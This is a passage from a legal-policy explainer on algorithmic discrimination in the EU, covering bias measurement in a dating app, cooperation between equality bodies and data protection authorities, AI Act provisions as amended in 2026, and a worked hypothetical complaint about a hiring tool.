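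Official records may also measure the wrong thing. Dutch statistics cover where people and their parents were born, not skin colour. A dark-skinned user with two Dutch-born parents counts as Dutch, while a light-skinned user with a German parent may count as having a migration background. If 400 users are misclassified in the first way and 800 in the second, the gap shrinks to 18, as it did with the program's estimates. Separating countries of origin would reduce the error.

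Van Bekkum suggests that a trusted third party that already holds the sensitive data might share them with the provider, ideally in anonymised form, so that the provider does not have to collect them. The provider could receive such data but could not pass on its own sensitive data, which seems to rule out a platform shared by many companies. The third party would also have records on only some of the app's users, who might be as unrepresentative as the volunteers.

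All of these methods become less reliable as groups get smaller. Ferrara found that standard measures often show bias in small groups, such as women of one ethnic origin and age band, when the difference is due to chance. Ferrara proposes tests that adjust for group size and identify when a group is too small to reach a conclusion. This problem makes it harder to follow the advice to test on a sample, because a smaller sample protects more people's privacy but can miss a real gap.

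### Changing the algorithm without ethnicity data

Breeze could also try to reduce the problem without measuring it. If popularity bias causes part of the disadvantage, reducing that bias should help dark-skinned users and everyone else the app rarely shows. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss one proposed algorithm that prioritizes users with a low estimated chance of a match, and another that makes every suggestion mutual, so that each active user's profile appears a minimum number of times. They caution that more research is needed on whether such methods work for less popular users.

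Some remedies are not technical. Breeze used to offer dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslim users. It now also lets users choose the place. It could also advertise more to dark-skinned people, since the algorithm's effect depends partly on who the other users are.

Breeze updated its public explanation of the system on 18 November 2026. If a user likes someone's profile, the app now guarantees that it will show that person the user's profile. The system counts how many communities two users share on the app but ignores what each community is about, because information about nationality or ethnicity could introduce bias. Breeze acknowledges that its data on communities can still reflect users' preferences.

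The system now uses photos as well as profile text to produce a numerical description that it compares with other profiles. In 2023, the institute found no direct discrimination partly because the system had no access to photos. If the numbers now capture skin colour and the system lowers someone's chances because of it, Breeze will find it harder to describe its method as neutral. Breeze could check whether this happens by comparing the results with and without photos for a sample of users whose skin colour it knows, which Article 4a now probably allows.

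## How the authorities work together and pass on cases

Breeze needed advice on both equality law and the GDPR, and no Dutch authority is responsible for both. In his 2018 study, Zuiderveen Borgesius advised equality bodies and data protection authorities to help each other with such problems. Data protection authorities would warn equality bodies about risky systems, and equality bodies would share their knowledge of discrimination, such as which groups to compare and when a difference needs justification.

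The advice works only if data protection authorities know about the risky systems, but an organisation that believes it has dealt with the risks does not have to share its impact assessment with them.

### Cooperation in France, Britain and Norway

In France, the Defender of Rights and the data protection authority, CNIL, have signed a cooperation agreement, and the Defender has a seat on CNIL's board. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025), written for the Council of Europe, reports that this seat lets the Defender learn of every case CNIL receives. This claim comes from an interview with the Defender's office, so it reflects only the Defender's side.

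The Defender's seat at CNIL helps it find out that a case exists, but not whether the case involves discrimination. CNIL receives more than 10,000 complaints a year, many from people who do not know how the organisation treated anyone else. The two institutions have worked together on advice, such as the recommendations on automated discrimination that the Defender published in partnership with CNIL in 2020. Cases they resolved together are harder to find. Both received complaints about Facebook's job adverts, but only the Defender is known to have reached a decision.

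France also has PEReN, a pool of about 20 data scientists that the Defender and other public bodies can use. This greatly helps an equality body that cannot afford its own specialists. But the economy ministry hosts the pool, which could be awkward if the Defender is investigating a government algorithm. Shrishak and Pénicaud recommend clear rules to protect equality bodies' independence in such arrangements.

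In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office worked together on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition funded by the science ministry to find new ways to deal with bias in AI, including human, institutional and statistical bias. The test cases came from higher education, finance, healthcare and recruitment, and the government announced the winners in 2024.

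A competition gives both regulators practice on real systems. However, the developers who enter want to cooperate, so it is weak evidence of how the regulators would handle a company that refuses to explain its model. The two regulators had received Global Witness's complaints about Facebook in 2021, but the complaints did not lead to a joint investigation.

The Norwegian equality body has worked with the data protection authority in a regulatory sandbox for AI. In a sandbox, a regulator helps selected organisations apply the law to a new system while they are still developing it. This is a good time to discuss discrimination because the developer can still change the target or drop a variable before the system harms anyone. A sandbox also avoids some confidentiality problems, since the developer has chosen to show its work to the regulators. However, the organisations that volunteer are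 probably not the ones that most need checking.

The AI Act will make sandboxes more common. Each EU member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027. If a system in the sandbox processes personal data, the data protection authority must be involved, and so must any other authority whose supervisory remit covers the system. This could include equality bodies, but a government might argue that a body with only advisory powers has no supervisory remit.

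### What gets in the way of a referral

The staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy under Article 54 of the GDPR, so an inspector who sees a bank's scoring formula cannot simply send it to the equality body. Equality bodies often have similar duties under national law.

An authority also needs a legal basis to share a file. A discrimination complaint often contains information about the complainant's ethnic origin, religion or health, so sending it to another authority is a further use of special category data. The complainant can agree to this, but their agreement does not cover other applicants' information or the company's trade secrets, which the file may also contain.

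According to Shrishak and Pénicaud, the AI Act provides for information sharing between market surveillance authorities and equality bodies, but an equality body and a data protection authority may need a separate legal basis to share information. They advise equality bodies to ask their governments for a broad legal basis. A cooperation agreement can settle who sends what and when, but it cannot give the authorities powers that the law does not provide.

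Authorities can cooperate to some extent without sharing files, by discussing a type of system without naming anyone or by publishing their findings. For example, the Dutch data protection authority's public report on the childcare model gave the equality body a detailed description of how the office had selected parents.

Unequal powers are another obstacle to passing on cases. A data protection authority has little reason to hand over a discrimination issue to an equality body that can only ask questions and make recommendations, even though the equality body knows more about discrimination.

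An equality body also needs someone on staff who can read technical documents, or who at least knows what to ask an outside expert. After its childcare investigation, the Dutch equality body planned to make such work a permanent part of its operations, ideally by training its lawyers and hiring data scientists.

Many cases are never referred because nobody notices that an algorithm was involved. Unia, a Belgian equality body, has a field for this in its complaint form, but told researchers that the field is so hard to find that people easily overlook it. Unia's staff are also so busy that they may not notice when several complaints concern the same organisation.

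Moving the field to the top would help only a little, because most complainants do not know whether a computer rejected them. It would probably be more useful for staff to ask about signs of an automated decision, such as a rejection that arrived four minutes after the applicant filled in an online questionnaire at midnight. If the complaint system also groups cases by employer and by software supplier, a caseworker can see when several people have described the same experience.

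### When one authority applies another's law

An authority may have to interpret a law that another authority enforces. The leading case is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the Court of Justice decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had prohibited Facebook from combining its users' data with data from other services and websites without their consent. It found that Facebook had abused its dominant position, and based this finding partly on a breach of the GDPR.

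The Court allowed a competition authority to examine compliance with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. But the authority has to cooperate with the data protection authorities:

- If a data protection authority or the Court has already decided on the same or similar conduct, the competition authority must follow that decision on the GDPR. It may still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
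- If it is unsure what such a decision covers, or if a data protection authority is investigating the conduct, it must consult that authority and may have to wait for its decision.
- If nobody is investigating but it believes that the conduct breaches the GDPR, it must also consult.
- The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time. If it does not answer or object, the competition authority may continue.

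The judgment does not mention equality bodies, but it is reasonable to infer that the duty applies to them, because the Court based it on sincere cooperation, a general principle of EU law that applies to all national authorities. An equality body that wants to declare a bank in breach of the GDPR is in much the same position as the German competition authority and should probably consult the data protection authority first.

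The inference is weaker when a data protection authority wants to conclude that discrimination occurred, because equality law does not make any single authority mainly responsible for interpreting it, and some equality bodies cannot issue decisions at all. Consulting the equality body would still be sensible. In the childcare affair, it could have pointed out that indirect discrimination does not depend on intention or foresight.

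Two authorities may also punish the same conduct twice. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits this for criminal penalties, which can include heavy administrative fines. In *bpost* (C-117/20), Belgium's postal regulator fined the national postal company €2.3 million over discounts that it considered discriminatory. A court annulled the fine because the discounts were not discriminatory. Meanwhile, the competition authority had fined the company about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts.

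In 2022, the Court of Justice held that a second set of proceedings on the same facts can be lawful. The two laws must pursue different legitimate aims, and clear rules must let companies foresee that both could apply. The authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties must fit the seriousness of the conduct.

The rule against punishing a company twice for the same conduct should seldom prevent an equality body and a data protection authority from both acting, since few equality bodies can impose fines and compensation for a victim is not normally a criminal penalty. A double fine is more likely if a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority both punish a company for the same biased data. *Bpost* gives these two authorities a good reason to contact each other early, because they can hardly show that they coordinated if they learn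 of each other's cases only after several years.

### What the AI Act offers equality bodies

Market surveillance authorities, which traditionally check the safety of products such as toys and machines, enforce most of the AI Act. The Netherlands and Ireland have said they prefer to divide this work among several regulators supported by a lead regulator, and France has given tasks to more than ten bodies, including CNIL, its data protection authority. An equality body may therefore need to deal with one authority about a hiring tool and another about a credit score.

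Equality bodies can obtain documents under Article 77 of the AI Act, but only if their government has put them on its list of authorities that protect fundamental rights. Governments had to publish these lists by 2 November 2024 and must keep them up to date, so they can still add or remove an equality body. According to Mittelstadt's (2024) handbook for equality bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, Ireland listed nine authorities, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission. The European Commission had not published a full EU list when Mittelstadt wrote.

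A listed equality body, or Article 77 body, has several ways to take part in enforcement:

| Provision | What it offers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Article 77, documents | Access to documents that the equality body needs for its work | No fixed deadline |
| Article 77, testing | If the documents are insufficient, the market surveillance authority must organise a technical test and closely involve the equality body | Covers only high-risk systems |
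| Article 73, incidents | The market surveillance authority must pass on reports of incidents that breach fundamental rights law | The provider first has to recognise the breach |
| Article 79, evaluation | If the market surveillance authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the equality body and cooperate with it | The market surveillance authority decides whether to start |
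| Article 82, consultation | The market surveillance authority must consult before it requires changes to a system that complies with the act but still poses a risk | The equality body comes in after an evaluation |

Testing may be the most valuable of these. Shrishak and Pénicaud describe a benefits system that works well for Black people overall but poorly for Black women. A test can reveal this problem, which the provider's documents will miss if they report results only by ethnic origin. Shrishak and Pénicaud recommend that the authorities agree in advance who will carry out tests, how long a "reasonable time" is and what "close involvement" means. These questions would be much harder to settle during a dispute with a company.

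The incident rule will probably uncover less discrimination. A hiring tool that wrongly ranks women below men keeps working normally, so its provider may see nothing to report. Shrishak and Pénicaud want market surveillance authorities to consult equality bodies whenever in doubt, even if that produces some false alarms.

Article 82 matters because a system can comply with the AI Act and still discriminate. A provider might examine its data for bias and document everything, but the system could still produce a difference between groups that a court would find unjustified. Compliance with the AI Act is therefore not a defence to a discrimination claim.

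The act also requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result and what they will do about it, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A private company that uses AI to choose employees does not normally have this duty.

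The assessment can overlap with a data protection impact assessment, so the European Union amended the act in July 2026 to let organisations refer to one document in the other or copy the relevant parts. This saves work and could give both authorities the same facts. But an organisation might copy a data protection assessment that hardly considered discrimination.

Mittelstadt warns that the system depends heavily on companies assessing themselves. Technical standards will largely determine what companies test and record, and manufacturers have a central role in writing those standards. If a standard requires only a comparison of men and women, a provider can follow it without checking the effect on older women. Equality bodies can read the finished documents, but they have little influence on the standards for writing them. Unlike most organisations outside industry, Equinet has taken part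 in the work on the standards.

Individuals can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it has no general duty to act on it, and the complainant has no formal role in what follows. Someone who wants a decision on their own case should therefore also go to an equality body or a data protection authority.

### How the 2026 amendments changed Article 77

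The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that also created Article 4a, rewrote the rule on documents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the act, shows the differences:

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents | Those about the high-risk uses listed in the act | Any information or documents that organisations create or keep under the act |
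| How the equality body gets them | It could make a request and had to inform the market surveillance authority | It asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary |
| Format | Accessible | Accessible and machine-readable |
| Cooperation | No general duty in Article 77 | Close cooperation, mutual assistance and exchange of information |

The change helps an equality body with weak powers. The body no longer has to argue with a software company about access, because a regulator with stronger powers must obtain the documents. It can also ask for documents about systems that are not high-risk. For example, a provider that decides its hiring tool falls outside the high-risk rules must record its reasons, and the equality body could ask to see them.

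The drawback is that the equality body now depends on the market surveillance authority, which must act "without undue delay" but may be short of staff or doubt that the equality body needs the documents. The amendments leave existing powers intact, so equality bodies that have their own power to demand information, such as Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, can still use it, but those that can only request information do not have this alternative.

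The new duty to cooperate may also make it easier to share files in countries where the data protection authority is a market surveillance authority too. The two institutions could then exchange information needed to enforce the AI Act or equality law. This is an inference from the text, and it may not apply to complaints that concern only the GDPR.

For some systems, the equality body has to deal with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility under the AI Act for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms such as Facebook. Article 75a allows it to use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act. A company could argue that this prevents an equality body from using the information in a discrimination case. The equality body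 could reply that Article 77 of the same act exists to help it do that.

Article 78 also requires everyone to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets such as source code. An equality body may therefore be able to read a document but not show it to the victim. Selection rates for women and men should be easier to disclose than a formula, since they reveal little about how the software works.

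Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026 and gives equality bodies a right to documents that most companies do not yet have to write. For listed high-risk uses, the amendments postponed duties including the technical documentation and the fundamental rights impact assessment until December 2027.

### Stronger equality bodies on paper

The two 2024 directives on equality bodies were meant to reduce the difference in powers. Article 4 of each directive requires states to give equality bodies the staff, equipment and money they need for all their tasks. The directives mention AI only in their preambles, but an equality body can use those passages to argue that it needs a data scientist. The directives also extend equality bodies' minimum mandate to discrimination at work based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, and to sex discrimination in social security, where the French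 dispute over benefit scores arose.

Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put the directives into national law. In July, the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 of the 27 because they had not reported that they had fully done so. Its *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists every member state except Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden. The 22 include Finland, France and the Netherlands, whose equality bodies have investigated several of the best-known cases, so the proceedings do not show that a country's equality body is weak.

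The 22 governments had two months to reply. If a government still has not complied, the Commission can send it a formal opinion and then take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties. ENIL's *The EU takes legal action against Member States*, a statement by a network of disabled people's organisations, notes that most such proceedings end before reaching the Court. In December 2026, an equality body in one of these countries may therefore still lack powers or resources that EU law requires.

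*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1197* (2026) sets common indicators for the functioning of equality bodies that deal with sex equality at work. Comparable figures should make it easier to see which governments have given their equality body a broad mandate but not the means to carry it out.

The Council of Europe's non-binding *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence*, adopted on 4 March 2026, calls on member states to support information sharing between equality bodies, data protection authorities and other regulators. States should also consider giving equality bodies the right to access information and test AI systems. This proposal is broader than Article 77 of the AI Act because it does not limit testing to high-risk systems or require requests to go through another regulator.

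The recommendation also suggests rules that shift the burden of proof, particularly if an organisation allegedly did nothing to prevent bias or failed to disclose information it had a duty to provide. A court could then hold a company's silence against it more readily than under *Meister*. However, states only "should consider" the measures in many of the important passages, so a government that considers a measure and does nothing has arguably complied. The recommendation is probably most useful to equality bodies as an argument when parliaments write national AI laws.

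### A complaint about a hiring tool

Suppose a logistics company buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool's provider first put it on the market in January 2028. In March, a woman who spent five years at home with her children applies for a job as a planner. The company rejects her overnight. She complains to the equality body, which is on her country's Article 77 list.

The case could then go through these steps:

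| Step | Legal basis | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Intake by the equality body | The 2024 directive on equality between women and men at work (2024/1500) and national law | Nobody realises that the company used AI |
| Referral to the data protection authority | The woman's consent for her own file, national law for anything else, and her right to complain under Article 77 of the GDPR | No legal basis for sharing other people's files, professional secrecy or a backlog |
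| Request for documents | Article 77(1) and (1a) of the AI Act | The government has not listed the equality body, or the market surveillance authority is slow |
| Testing | Article 77(3) of the AI Act | No suitable data, money or agreed method |
| Correction of the tool | Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act, and Article 58 of the GDPR | The authorities disagree about whether there is a breach or a risk |
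| Compensation | The 2006 directive on sex equality at work and national law | The time limit for a claim has passed, or the company justifies the practice |

At intake, the caseworker asks how quickly the rejection arrived and sees the provider's name at the bottom of the email. Two other women have complained about the same company. The caseworker asks each of them for permission to share her file, which avoids a search for another legal basis later.

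The woman also complains to the data protection authority herself, under Article 77 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 77 of the AI Act). As a party to the complaint, she is entitled to learn the outcome and can pass it on to the equality body. The authority uses its power to demand information and finds that the company automatically rejected everyone below a certain rank. This finding allows her to use the GDPR's right to an explanation, and she learns that her career break lowered her score.

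Meanwhile, the equality body asks the market surveillance authority for the provider's technical documentation. The provider had compared men and women in its test data and found almost no difference. But hardly anyone in those data had taken a career break, so the comparison is weak evidence about the people who applied to this company. The equality body explains this in a reasoned request for a test.

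The market surveillance authority arranges for an independent laboratory to run the company's 400 applications through the tool, first as it is and then without the penalty for career breaks. The company invites the top 100 to an interview:

| | Women invited, out of 160 | Men invited, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool as the company used it | 25 (15.6%) | 75 (31.3%) |
| Without the career-break penalty | 36 (22.5%) | 64 (26.7%) |

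Men were twice as likely as women to get an interview. The gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the penalty, the gap is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The test therefore identifies both a disadvantage for women and the practice that mostly caused it.

If the tool breaches the AI Act, the market surveillance authority can order the provider to correct it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the tool complies with the act, the authority can still require changes under Article 82. The data protection authority can fine the company and order it to stop using the penalty. The woman receives no money from any of these measures.

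To get compensation, she has to settle with the company or sue it, with the equality body's support if national law and its budget allow. The test results should be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. The company may reply that planners need up-to-date experience, but it would have to show that penalizing any career break is a suitable and necessary way to find planners who have it. A short interview question about recent software might work better. Even if she wins, she may not receive the full salary she missed, because 36 women would have been invited without the penalty and she might not have been one of them.

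Time limits are the greatest danger to her claim. National law may give her only a few months to start a discrimination case, and the referral, documents and test could easily take longer. The equality body should therefore file her claim or get an extension at the start, and add the evidence later.

If she complained in December 2026 instead, she could still use equality law and the GDPR, but the provider would not yet have to keep the AI Act's technical documentation, and the equality body would have little basis for demanding a test. Waiting until December 2027 might not help either, because the high-risk rules would not apply to a tool the provider had already put on the market by then, unless its design changed significantly. For tools intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.
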